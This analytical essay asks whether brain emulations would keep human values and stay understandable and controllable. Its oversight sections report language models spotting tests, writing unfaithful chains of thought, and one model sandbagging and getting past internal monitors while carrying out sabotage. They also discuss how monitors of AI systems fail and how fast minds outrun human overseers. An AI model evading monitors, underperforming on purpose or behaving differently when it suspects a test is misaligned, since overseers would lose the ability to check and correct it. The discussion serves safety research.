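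The net-harm post argues that a project "degrades its safety case" each time it fills a gap by training the model on overall behaviour. Many learning rules would let a network learn well, but only a few of them match the human one, and training selects whatever works. A training signal for usefulness is easy to find, while one for being human or being good is much harder. Training the model to imitate people only partly solves this, because language models imitate people fairly accurately without working like them internally or generalising as they would. The finished emulation would combine part of a human brain with effective machinery of unknown character, and its abilities would have improved more than its resemblance to a human.

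The post's example is an emulation that is just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, as it applies learning rules that do the same job as the human ones in a different way. Some invented numbers show why nobody might notice. Suppose the wrong rule shifts what the emulation cares about by 0.1% a day, always in the same direction. Thirty seconds is 1/2,880 of a day, so a 30-second test would have to detect a shift of

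0.1% ÷ 2,880 ≈ 0.000035%

which no psychological test could do. After a year of compounding, the shift is 1.001³⁶⁵ − 1, or about 44%. If the daily errors pointed in random directions they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift after a year would be about 0.1% × √365, or 1.9%. A wrong learning rule is likely to produce the first kind of error, because the same mistake operates at every synapse on every day.

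The objection is much weaker when the gap is in the brain's state. If the software guesses some synapse strengths wrongly, the emulation starts with a few false memories or clumsy habits, but it still learns by human rules and may correct them. The update rules are therefore the worst gap to fill this way, and they are also the largest.

Thiergart suggests that if AI fills in missing tissue from sparse samples, researchers could test whether the reconstruction's activity is statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real tissue. She adds that something important might never show up in the recordings. The dialogue also covers an extreme version, close to distillation, in which engineers train a large network to predict neural activity. Thiergart fears that such a network could behave unpredictably in situations it had not encountered.

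Another participant is more hopeful. He distinguishes human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look and behave similarly but work differently, and expects an emulation's anatomical structure to make it more likely to be human-like. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many of a thing's features is to be that thing. He also thinks researchers could test whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as the biological brain's responses.

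Dennett's principle is persuasive when there are many features to match. A model that reproduced a person's reactions, moods, memories and mistakes over a month would probably contain something close to her learning rules. But researchers would have almost nothing to match for changes that take years, because scanning kills the original and nobody can observe how she would have developed. They could only check whether the emulation ages roughly as people in general do.

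Researchers could also be wrong about which brain features matter for decency. The net-harm post suggests that a human-like conscience may depend on many separate features, and that a project working up from nothing could produce a capable mind before it had all of them. This argument rests on plausibility, and the post acknowledges that it gives only fanciful examples where it should cite real cases of brain abnormality.

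### Antidepressants, gene variants and lost sleep

djbinder gives four examples, mostly from pharmacology and genetics, as evidence that small errors in the update rules would matter. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressant, alter how people process emotions and behave. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair the formation of memories. A difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style. Lack of sleep disrupts the process that makes new memories last, which depends on cells making proteins.

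On the other hand, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. djbinder concludes that the brain's fast signalling tolerates a lot of damage, while its update rules are sensitive to molecular detail. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules would still talk coherently, but its learning, moods and personality would diverge from the original's, much as a person's might after years of taking a drug.

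Benzodiazepines, however, work within an hour or so by strengthening fast inhibitory signals between neurons, so their effect on memory is not evidence about slow rules alone. SSRIs are a better example because they raise serotonin levels within hours, but patients usually wait weeks for their mood to improve. The COMT finding is the weakest of the four because reported links between single gene variants and mental traits have often failed to replicate.

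Altering a person is also very different from taking away her human values. People with either version of the COMT gene are ordinary humans with ordinary drives. Most of the millions of people who take antidepressants still love the same people and hold the same moral convictions. These examples are therefore good evidence that a slightly wrong emulation might not stay like the person it copies, but poor evidence that it would stop being like a human at all.

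djbinder mentions one possibility that would be worse, which is that wrong update rules could push an emulation into states that no biological brain can reach. Studies of drugs and genes can't show how likely that is, because every patient in them had a living brain, with a metabolism that kept it within limits.

### Long lives at high speed

Speeding up an emulation changes neither its innate drives nor the human way it develops, but it gives the emulation far more subjective time to develop. At five times human speed, a ten-year project lasts 50 subjective years, about the length of a long career. At 100 times human speed, it lasts 1,000 subjective years.

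The values an enhanced emulation ends up with are human in the sense that human rules of learning produced them. This is not very reassuring, because human learning also produced the beliefs of a man who joins a violent cult.

A short forum post, *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, describes a kind of change that makes long lives harder to predict. It distinguishes ordinary learning, where new data adjusts a mind's existing hypotheses, from "deep change", which alters things one would have counted as core or fundamental. The post is about artificial agents, and it argues that a design can look stable, even when the agent reflects on itself, because the written description covers only part of its agency.

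People go through deep changes too, such as losing a religion, but an ordinary lifetime is long enough for only a few. Over 1,000 subjective years, an emulated person might go through dozens. She could endorse each change when she made it and still end up with values that would have horrified her at the start. To detect this drift, her overseers would have to compare her with the person she was at the start, because asking whether she is happy with her latest change of mind would not reveal it.

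The other danger is isolation. In a LessWrong discussion of emulation, one participant wondered how long subjective time and a lack of company would affect an uploaded person's mind. Another thought the problem was minor, because humans evolved in small forager bands and anyone who could afford to run one fast emulation could afford several slower ones. Ten emulations at a tenth of the speed need about as much hardware as one at full speed. Such company would probably keep emulated people sane, but it would do less to keep their values steady, because the members of a small, isolated group can drift together.

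The first participant also suggested slowing the emulation down whenever she talks to biological people. The cost of doing so is easy to calculate. Suppose she spends one hour of each subjective day at human speed and the other 23 at N times human speed. Her day then takes 1 + 23/N hours of clock time, and her average speed is

24 ÷ (1 + 23/N)

At five times human speed this average is 4.3, so an hour of outside company a day slows the emulation only a little. At 100 times it is only 19.5, and at 1,000 times it is 23.5. However fast the hardware becomes, the average cannot exceed 24. A very fast emulation can therefore provide its full benefit only if she gives up nearly all ordinary contact with people outside, whose values she is supposed to share.

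### Copies of the same values

Copying preserves the values a person has at the moment of copying, along with any faults that gap-filling introduced. If the emulation has a wrong learning rule, every copy has it, so agreement among a hundred copies provides no reassurance. Once the copies begin to drift, operators could reset them to their saved state, but the copies would lose whatever they had learned since.

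Researchers could also let 100 copies of one person diverge by having them spend a year in different jobs, including lonely or powerful ones, and then compare what they care about. If the copies still largely agreed, that would be good evidence that the person's values don't depend much on circumstances. If some had become callous, researchers would know which circumstances to avoid. The test would miss any drift that all 100 copies shared, so it can't replace a comparison with ordinary human development.

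### A larger cortex with the same drives

Enlarging a brain takes it outside the range in which anyone has observed its values. The most promising way to limit the damage to those values would be to enlarge only the parts that learn and leave the parts that supply motives unchanged. Byrnes's account of the brain suggests that it is divided this way, though he offers the account as a guide for AI safety research and doesn't propose enlarging brains.

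Byrnes argues that the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, while the core logic of innate drives belongs to what he calls the Steering Subsystem, mostly older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. He describes this subsystem as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons with odd, specific jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. A handful of laboratories specialise in these groups, including those of Catherine Dulac and Dayu Lin, and together they characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Byrnes wants complete wiring diagrams of brains partly because they would show researchers which groups to study first.

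The case for enlarging only the cortex starts with another distinction Byrnes draws, between what an AI system is rewarded for and the machinery that finds ways to get the reward. He says practically everyone who builds this kind of AI works on the machinery and ignores the choice of reward, which suggests that the two are separable. If they are also separable in the brain, extra cortex only adds machinery. The person would get better at understanding the world, and the same circuits would still make her feel lonely when she was alone and troubled when a friend was in pain.

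An argument from the opposite camp gives this some support. The net-harm post warns that someone could take an emulation of a mouse's brain, multiply its cortex many times and train the result into a powerful AI. That fear makes sense only if more cortex brings more ability regardless of the drives attached to it. If a large cortex can be combined with a mouse's drives, or with no drives at all, it could presumably be combined with human ones.

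The case against starts with the difference between drives and values. Loneliness makes people want company, but they have to learn whether to value friendship, fame or membership of a church. On Byrnes's picture, this learning happens largely in the cortex. Damage to the frontal part of the cortex can make a considerate person callous or reckless even when her memory and hypothalamus are unharmed. So whatever the new cortex learned could change the person's present values.

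The drives also depend on the cortex for information. A circuit for compassion in the hypothalamus cannot recognise on its own that a colleague is grieving, so it has to rely on signals from the cortex. In a child, the two develop together. A suddenly enlarged cortex would form concepts that no human has had, and nobody knows whether the old circuits would respond to them. For example, the enhanced emulation might or might not feel compassion for people affected by a plan that only it could understand.

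Even drives that worked perfectly could produce new behavior. The same liking for sweetness that led foragers to eat ripe fruit led people who knew some chemistry to make soft drinks. A much cleverer person might find equally unnatural ways to satisfy her wish for approval, such as surrounding herself with admirers made for the purpose.

The net-harm writer made a related objection to Byrnes's research, arguing that it will probably fail to explain whether a mind's values survive reflection and growth because it avoids the central question of how intelligence works. Byrnes replied that the writer was asking for something impossible and unnecessary, since a mind with a good disposition can be left to make decisions that nobody could have predicted. Applied to an enlarged brain, their disagreement is about whether a good disposition stays good when the mind becomes much more capable.

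The case that an enhanced emulation keeps human values is stronger for small enlargements. The enlarged brain could still be within the ordinary range of sizes, and there is no reason to think people at the upper end of that range have less human values. For a brain with twice the normal cortex, the objections are stronger, because they identify specific ways values could change, while the case in favour depends on drives and learning being separable to a degree nobody has demonstrated. Experiments on emulated mice could test part of this assumption. If mice with twice the normal cortex still cared for their pups and sought company as usual, it would be reasonable to expect human drives to survive too, though mice could not provide much evidence about convictions.

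### Searching for smarter brains

Architectural edits can act on any part of the mechanism. An edit to the hypothalamus could remove a drive, and an edit to the update rules could alter how a person's values develop without changing her present ones. djbinder argues that if small biochemical changes alter personality, then making someone substantially smarter should alter it more, because that is a far larger intervention. This is a sensible default, but the size of a change to the brain is at best a rough guide to its effect on personality. Some people remain recognisably themselves after half the brain is removed, and a small dose of some drugs can temporarily change a person's character beyond recognition.

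Engineers who didn't know which edits would make a brain smarter could search for them blindly. A LessWrong post on what would happen if emulations came before de novo AI describes using evolutionary algorithms to do this. This would resemble the selection among copies that Shulman describes, except that engineers would make small random changes to each copy's brain instead of teaching each copy by a different method.

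The search might not succeed. Robin Hanson argues that brains are fragile and that nearly all random changes would harm them. The post's author replies that brains seem surprisingly robust, since people can function after losing a hemisphere, and that electrical stimulation can already improve performance at some narrow tasks. The author reports that Hanson, in conversation, was not very confident that nobody would use evolutionary search to raise intelligence, but did not expect dramatic effects on society.

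The author expects the search to cause significant value drift because people understand brains too poorly to select for intelligence alone. A problem-solving test does not measure values, so if a random change improves a copy's memory but also makes it indifferent to other people, the copy scores well and its indifference passes to the next generation. Some changes might raise scores *because* they alter values, for instance by making a copy care only about the puzzle in front of it.

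How fast the drift builds up depends on whether the changes in values are mostly random side effects or mostly favoured by the test. If each generation moves the emulation's values by a distance d, the typical distance after n generations is about d√n when the movements are random, and closer to dn when the test consistently favours certain values. Stopping after 10 generations instead of 100 would therefore reduce the drift by a factor of about 3 in the first case and 10 in the second.

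The author proposes two ways to limit the damage. The first is to stop the search early, once engineers have created minds somewhat cleverer than any human whose values have not moved very far. Those minds would then design a safe de novo AI. The second is to leave a long time between generations, so that the improved brains can work out how to change the search to reduce further drift. The author hopes that an emulation would at some point understand brains well enough to improve itself with hardly any drift, before its values had changed too much.

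Generations would naturally be long to some extent, because the best test of a mind is to give it time with hard problems. Unless someone finds a quicker test, each generation will take a good deal of subjective time. If each took a subjective month, 100 generations would take more than eight subjective years, or 20 months of clock time at five times human speed.

Relying on the improved brains is a problem because they would judge the drift using values that had already drifted. A mind that has lost some of its compassion has no particular motive to restore it, and if it learns how to protect its values from further change, it will protect the ones it has. The proposal works better if the unaltered emulation keeps running and decides whether each new generation may continue. But she would have to judge minds cleverer than her own, and some of them might know which answers would win her approval.

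The author also notes a bias in who would take part. Most random changes are harmful, so the search would produce many psychologically broken copies. Emulated people who would let this happen to copies of themselves may be less cautious than those who refuse. Both proposals also require everyone able to run such a search to show the same restraint, even if a rival would gain by continuing.

If the search did corrupt an emulation's values, the result might be less extreme than with a badly designed AI. The author thinks a superintelligence built from scratch would most likely lead either to the best achievable future or to extinction, depending on whether its makers got its goals right. An emulation starts with human values and might lose only some of them, so outcomes in between are more likely. The author adds that outcomes worse than extinction become slightly more likely too, because human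 brains have a capacity for malice.

A commenter doubted that there would be any middle ground, since a small change in a powerful mind's goals need not produce a small change in what it does. The author's answer depends on how the goals change. Suppose that a mind ranks possible futures by a weighted sum of the things it cares about:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where each u measures how well a future does on one goal and each w is the weight on that goal. If some available future does nearly as well as possible on every goal at once, changing the weights a little makes hardly any difference, because the mind will still choose that future or one very like it. More power makes such a future easier to reach. If a weight falls to zero, as when an edit removes compassion altogether, the chosen future may do arbitrarily badly on that goal, and more power makes the loss worse.

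The commenter objected that no future can satisfy both empathy and sadism. The author replied that most pairs of goals are not directly opposed. That is probably true, but a few opposed pairs may be enough to cause a disaster. When two goals conflict completely, a powerful mind pursues the one with more weight, so an edit that raised the weight of cruelty from slightly below that of compassion to slightly above it would reverse the mind's choice.

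## Can people still understand and keep up with it?

An edit that left a mind slightly more cruel than kind would do less harm if somebody noticed in time. The emulation-first case assumes somebody would, because people can understand how an emulation thinks and keep pace with it. These are separate claims. An emulation is legible if ordinary psychology predicts its behaviour and people can make sense of that behaviour when they watch it. Overseers keep pace if they can follow events soon enough to step in. Someone who watches last night's security footage may understand the burglary but is too late to stop it, while someone listening to a live conversation in a language she doesn't speak hears it in time to step in but doesn't understand it.

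### Recording a brain without understanding it

The operators of an emulation could record the activity of every neuron and the strength of every synapse, which no neuroscientist has been able to do with a living brain. Shulman thought observing the software directly would help reveal a copy's loyalties. But Sandberg and Bostrom had already pointed out that making a one-to-one copy of a brain takes little understanding, and that its makers may not understand the behaviour it produces.

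In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the chip from an early Atari games console to test whether complete data about a system would be enough to understand it. Other engineers had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and simulated the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to play *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip with the standard methods of neuroscience. When they disabled one transistor at a time, 1,565 of them made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped only one or two. A naive researcher might have concluded that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*, but these transistors do elementary jobs such as addition, which one game happened to need and another didn't. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into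 several types, although the chip has only one.

Engineers understand this chip completely, so the failure lay in the methods. Those methods have improved since 2017, but the human brain has about 25 million neurons for every transistor on the chip, and there is no design manual to check the results against.

The legibility premise doesn't depend on reading neurons, though. People predict what their colleagues will do without seeing inside their heads, and a baseline emulation would be as easy to understand as the person it copies. Recordings matter most when ordinary observation fails, above all when the emulated person is hiding something. Operators could record a copy of her telling lies and truths on request, then train a program to distinguish the two. The program might work quite well on her, but it would be less reliable for lies she badly wanted to get away with, or after years of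 further learning had changed her brain.

### How speed-up breaks pace

The subjective time that passes while nobody is watching is the clock time multiplied by the emulation's speed.

| Speed relative to a human | Overseer takes 10 minutes to react | Overseer leaves for an hour | Overseer leaves for an 8-hour night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 5 | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 40 hours |
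| 100 | 17 hours | 4 days | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 42 days | 11 months |

djbinder estimates that present hardware limits emulations to roughly five times human speed in practice. At that speed, an emulation gets through a full working week between one morning's check and the next. This is awkward for overseers but familiar, since many managers check on their staff once a week. At 1,000 times human speed, if an overseer takes ten minutes to notice a problem and switch it off, the emulation has a week to act.

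People can understand each recorded episode as well as before. If two emulations quarrel at 1,000 times human speed, a psychologist could slow down the recording and interpret it like any other quarrel. But watching everything would take many reviewers. An emulation that is awake for 16 hours of each subjective day lives through 16N waking hours per clock day at N times human speed. If each reviewer watches eight hours of recordings a day, the operators need 2N reviewers per emulation, which is 10 at five times human speed and 2,000 at 1,000 times. Each reviewer would see only a fragment. A plan that developed over several subjective months would be spread across hundreds of shifts, and reviewers who had missed the earlier months would find much of the conversation hard to follow.

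Operators could also pause the emulation while they catch up, and she would notice nothing. Suppose they stop her after each subjective hour while a single reviewer watches a fraction p of it at normal speed. Her average speed is then

N ÷ (1 + pN)

which can never exceed 1/p. If the reviewer watches a tenth of each hour, an emulation that could run at five times human speed averages 3.3, and one that could run at 1,000 times averages 9.9. Ten reviewers dividing the same recordings would raise the ceiling from 10 to 100. Pausing therefore works well for modest speed-ups and wastes most of a large one. A project racing a rival, as in Salamon's example of the arms race, would be reluctant to accept that.

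### Overseers who run at the same speed

The usual reply is that emulations can do the watching, as Salamon proposed for later AI systems. In her talk she illustrated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Faster computers make dangerous experiments easier for biological people, who stay at the same speed. Salamon pointed out that emulations would speed up with the computers, so they would not fall behind the AI programs they were experimenting with. The LessWrong post on evolutionary search adds that fast emulations would have a long time to watch each generation of altered brains.

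The same reasoning applies to emulations that oversee other emulations. An overseer running at 1,000 times human speed can keep up with a worker running at the same speed, but the biological people in charge can follow neither. They depend on the overseer's honesty and judgement, so the premise about trusted individuals must also make up for the failure of the premise about pace.

A design in Shulman's 2010 paper would reduce this dependence. He proposed it for treaty inspections between states run by rival groups of emulations, but it would also suit a laboratory. Each inspection team would include copies from every group in the coalition, and each member would have an independent way to raise the alarm. Messages would be public and too short to hide codes. Operators would regularly return the whole team to a saved state.

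Resetting an overseer prevents her from drifting or slowly coming to sympathise with the people she watches. It also erases what she has learned about them, so she would have to detect any gradual change in their behaviour from notes left by her earlier selves. Mixing the groups matters because copies of one person share her flaws and might all miss the same thing.

This sort of arrangement already exists in AI, where it is now common for one language model to monitor another, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor may read the other model's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting), or both. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report by the Brazilian news outlet Exame, describes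 an AISI simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

The result is tentative because OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation, and Exame also mentions experiments in which the extra text helped the monitor. One possible explanation is that a monitor becomes less likely to flag an action after reading a plausible justification for it. Another is that models from the same family miss the same problems, a risk that AISI raises. Both explanations would apply to an emulated overseer watching copies of herself.

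AI researchers also face pressure to delegate oversight. Inc. Russia, an online magazine for entrepreneurs, reported on a letter that AISI's leadership sent to the British prime minister in November 2026. According to OpenAI figures in the letter, the company's average researcher now manages nearly six eight-hour days of AI work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. That is slightly more to oversee than one emulation running at five times human speed. AISI's leadership warns that once AI systems produce more than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

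### Testing from a saved state

Copying can make an emulation easier to understand than any biological person. A psychologist can test whether someone would take a bribe only once, because afterwards that person knows about the experiment. With an emulation, researchers can start two copies from the same saved state and offer the bribe to only one. If the software repeats the same random noise in both runs, any difference in what the copies do comes from the bribe, because they were identical until that moment. The researchers can also try a larger bribe or have a more persuasive friend make the offer, and they can replay the decision as often as they like while recording different parts of the emulated brain.

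Exact replays don't show how often she would misbehave, so the scenes have to vary. If she behaves well in n independent scenes, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that her rate of misbehaviour in scenes of that kind is below about 3/n. A thousand clean results would put it below 0.3%. That is more than employers know about job applicants, but she and her copies could still fail up to 30 times if they faced 10,000 similar temptations. At djbinder's rental prices, a thousand one-hour scenes at human speed would cost between $20 million and $80 million.

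The test results are most useful if operators run copies from the same saved state that researchers tested, in the kind of narrow role Salamon imagined. A copy who wakes from that state, does a familiar task for an hour and then stops has little time to change. If she continues for ten subjective years, the results describe who she used to be, and researchers have to save her new state and repeat the tests.

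A good test also requires that she not recognise it. She would remember none of the earlier runs, but she would know that she was an emulation and that operators stage emergencies. If they stage k emergencies for every real one and she can't tell them apart, she should put the chance that this one is staged at

k ÷ (k + 1)

which is 99.9% for 999 staged emergencies. This can work in the overseers' favour. A copy who was waiting for a chance to misbehave would nearly always pick a staged one and get caught, so she would have a reason to behave well every time. The deterrent disappears if she finds a reliable sign that an emergency is real, and then a thousand clean results show only how she acts when she thinks people are watching.

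Language models already pick up such signs. According to Exame, OpenAI looked at how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one particular test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. The models were sometimes wrong about the real sessions, but the gap shows that the test looked different from ordinary work. An emulated person would have better reason to be suspicious than these models do, since her whole world is software under someone else's control.

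Researchers can test an emulation with a simulated bribe, but they can't easily simulate ten subjective years in charge of a country's computer networks, with millions of people responding as they really would. Misbehaviour would matter most in situations like that. Realistic tests also raise an ethical problem, because if emulations are conscious, a convincing emergency would frighten them every time it was staged. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, treat unsafe AI and the mistreatment of AI systems that deserve moral consideration as two dangers that developers must avoid together.

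### Minds outside the norms

Psychological tests work by comparison with other people. A questionnaire that screens for antisocial traits is useful because researchers gave it to many people and found out how those with each score went on to behave. They measured

P(behaviour | score, ordinary human brain)

and to screen an altered emulation they would need

P(behaviour | score, this alteration)

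which nobody has measured. The two may be equal, and for an emulation with 5% more cortex, whose brain may still be of ordinary size, they probably nearly are. For a doubled cortex or a new learning rule, there is no such reason to expect it.

Intelligence test scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so only about one person in 30,000 scores above 160. A sample of a few thousand people probably includes no one in that range, and the test can't place an emulation who is cleverer still. Character tests also have a further weakness, because a cleverer person is better at guessing which answers look healthy.

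People's everyday impressions of an emulation could also become unreliable. People with Parkinson's disease often lose some of their facial expression, and strangers tend to misread them as cold or unhappy when their feelings are intact. A small change in the brain has broken the link between what they feel and what others see. An architectural edit to an emulation could create a more dangerous mismatch by removing its sympathy but leaving its warm voice and sympathetic face unchanged.

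Researchers could develop new norms for altered minds, but copying one edited emulation would not help them much. Norms describe how people differ from one another, so a thousand copies of the same person count as a single subject. Researchers would need to make the same edit to emulations of many different people and follow each one long enough to see how they behave. At five times human speed, ten subjective years of follow-up would take two calendar years. The resulting norms would apply only to that edit.

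Enlargement also creates a problem that better norms would not solve. Overseers may be confident that a mind means well and still be unable to tell whether its plan is good. Patients have the same problem with a surgeon's advice, but they can check the surgeon's record and ask another surgeon. Overseers of the first doubled brain could do neither, because it would have no record and there would be no comparable mind to ask.

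### Are language models easier to read?

So far the premise has weakened only relative to the baseline emulation. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder argues that it never gave emulations much of an advantage over designed AI, because bounded and predictable cognition is far easier to engineer into a purpose-built system than to inherit from a brain. People can also see much more of the internal states of language models, and by the time anyone builds an emulation, they will have put far more effort into designing and testing AI systems. djbinder suspects that the effects of an alteration would also be harder to interpret in an emulation than in a system whose architecture its makers control.

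The claim about bounded cognition is clearly true of a chess program, which will only ever play chess. It is less clearly true of systems that could replace a team of researchers. Companies train such systems more than they design them, and Taylor and colleagues write that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended. A human brain at least has familiar limits. It gets tired, forgets things and can attend to only a little at once. But these limits are poor protection once an emulation is enhanced, because enhancement is largely meant to remove them. Operators who restart a copy from a rested state every morning have already removed fatigue.

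Emulations and language models are both software, so operators could record either one completely, and Jonas and Kording's warning about recordings applies to both. Researchers have far more practice with language models and can experiment on them cheaply. They can also read a model's chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. An emulation has no equivalent, because an emulated person could think aloud if asked but would leave most of her thoughts unspoken.

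That advantage may not last. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a fragile opportunity and acknowledged that some misbehaviour would slip through. Chains of thought also leave things out. Exame describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. People are unreliable in the same way, and in some experiments they have confidently explained choices they never made.

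In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance, since a model that can't control its chain of thought will find it hard to hide anything there. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six months later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

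OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. But the system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell in the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card calling the decrease "substantial".

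Models' written reasoning will probably keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning people can read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Taylor and colleagues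 tracked several properties that make monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

This evidence weakens djbinder's comparison but doesn't refute it. Chains of thought are only one way to understand a language model, and researchers may develop better ones long before anyone has an emulation to study. Still, the legibility premise looks stronger for a baseline emulation than it did in early 2026. Ordinary psychology will describe an unaltered human brain as well in 2050 as it does now, but chains of thought, the most useful way to understand language models, have become less informative within a single year.

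Engineers who improved emulations by trial and error would become less able to understand them through ordinary psychology as the brains changed. Language models are becoming harder to read partly because their makers train them for results, and keeping whichever altered brains score best would be much the same thing. The engineers would also have no chain of thought to read instead.

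## Does trust in the original person carry over to copies and altered versions?

When people can no longer read an altered mind, they may have to fall back on what they know about the person it came from. A team building an emulation can choose to scan the brain of someone whose conduct others have watched for decades. That person's record is then evidence about how the emulation will behave.

This premise is more demanding than the one about human values, since a perfect emulation of a swindler would have human values and still swindle people. A person's track record helps because it is about that person rather than human beings in general.

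The generic emulations that Schons expects to come first would have no such record. In a fictional scenario by Bradley and Saad, a company builds one such emulation, called Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to the average. She is incoherent at first, and engineers spend the equivalent of several million years of brain activity making her coherent. They then trick her into believing that she has escaped, and offer her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and try again. Refining her goals takes about 10 million subjective years, which pass in just under two years of clock time. At five times human speed, that would require about a million copies running in parallel.

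Emma isn't any of the original volunteers, though some of them may have been admirable people. Any trust she earns comes from tests, as it would for a de novo AGI, and passing them shows mainly that she does what the company wants. At the end of the story, the company prepares special editions of her for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

### How much a good record is worth

Even a perfect emulation of a well-known person raises doubts, starting with who would volunteer. Scanning will probably destroy the brain, and early attempts may fail, so volunteers will tend to be people who accept large risks. That is a worrying trait in someone who may end up running a dangerous research project. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 5% of otherwise suitable candidates are reckless, and that 1 in 100 of the reckless would volunteer but only 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The reckless share of the volunteers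 is then

(0.05 × 0.01) ÷ (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 34%

A project could avoid some of this by scanning people who arranged to have their brains frozen after death, since they had little left to lose. But there are few of them, and nobody can interview them first. Salamon suggests that emulation itself might make people more careful. Someone who could live indefinitely has more to lose and more reason to think about the long term. She may also take the dangers of the next radical change in technology seriously because she has lived through one.

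A candidate also built her record under ordinary social checks. An accountant who never stole had auditors, colleagues and a family who would have been ashamed of her, and she would have gone to prison herself if convicted. Her honesty under those conditions is weak evidence of what she would do without them. As an emulation, she might have no equals who could restrain her. Or her operators might be able to pause, copy or delete her at will. We can learn little from her life as a free citizen about how she would behave as someone else's property, and even a decent person might feel entitled to deceive her captors.

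Great power may also change people. Some leaders who were principled in opposition became tyrants in office, and few observers could have predicted which ones would. The most useful track record would be that of someone who had held great power and given it up, but such people are rare, and none has held the kind of power a thousand fast copies would have.

The LessWrong writer who estimated an emulation's hardware needs in 2026 doubts that an emulated human would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI system. The writer thinks even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike ordinary life, and an imperfect one might be like someone drunk or insane.

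The strength of this argument depends on how much tests can show. For most of her life, a candidate didn't know that anyone would study her conduct, and her actions had real consequences. Few laboratory tests meet both conditions. But a widely used AI model also builds up a record over millions of real tasks, although its successor has to start a new one. An unaltered emulation of a well-known person probably has the stronger claim to trust for an ordinary job, but neither kind of record includes many situations comparable to the extraordinary jobs that proponents have in mind.

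### Ten people and ten copies

Copying changes what it means to trust someone with power. Suppose that each of ten officials has a 5% chance of abusing her position. If the ten are independent, the chance that they all do so is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

If the ten were instead exact copies of one official, all facing the same choice, their decisions would not be independent. The 5% expresses uncertainty about what this official would do, and her copies would all do the same as her. The chance that all ten abuse their position is therefore close to 5%.

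Whether copies are more dangerous depends on how many abusers it takes to cause a disaster.

| Abusers needed for a disaster | Risk with ten independent people | Risk with ten exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 40% | About 5% |
| At least six | 1 in 360,000 | About 5% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 trillion | About 5% |

Ten copies of a carefully chosen person are safer than ten different people when a single traitor could cause a disaster, for instance by releasing a virus from a laboratory, but far more dangerous when the disaster requires a conspiracy, such as a coup. Juries and double signatures work because different people are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same moment, so if two copies of one person hold the two keys to a missile, the second key adds almost no protection.

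Real groups fall between these extremes. People influence one another, so 1 in 10 trillion is too optimistic for a real committee, and copies who have lived apart no longer face quite the same choice. But even a partly shared weakness keeps the risk of joint failure high. Suppose half of the 5% comes from a flaw that all the copies share and half from circumstances that vary. The chance that all ten go wrong is still about 2.5%, more than 200 billion times the figure for independent people.

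Even identical copies don't always cooperate. If the original mainly wants money for herself, or wants to rule her country, each copy will want the same for itself and they will be rivals. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect copying to produce agents with identical motivations when their goals don't refer to themselves. Copies of someone who wants her country to prosper, for example, can work together.

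### Shulman's superorganisms

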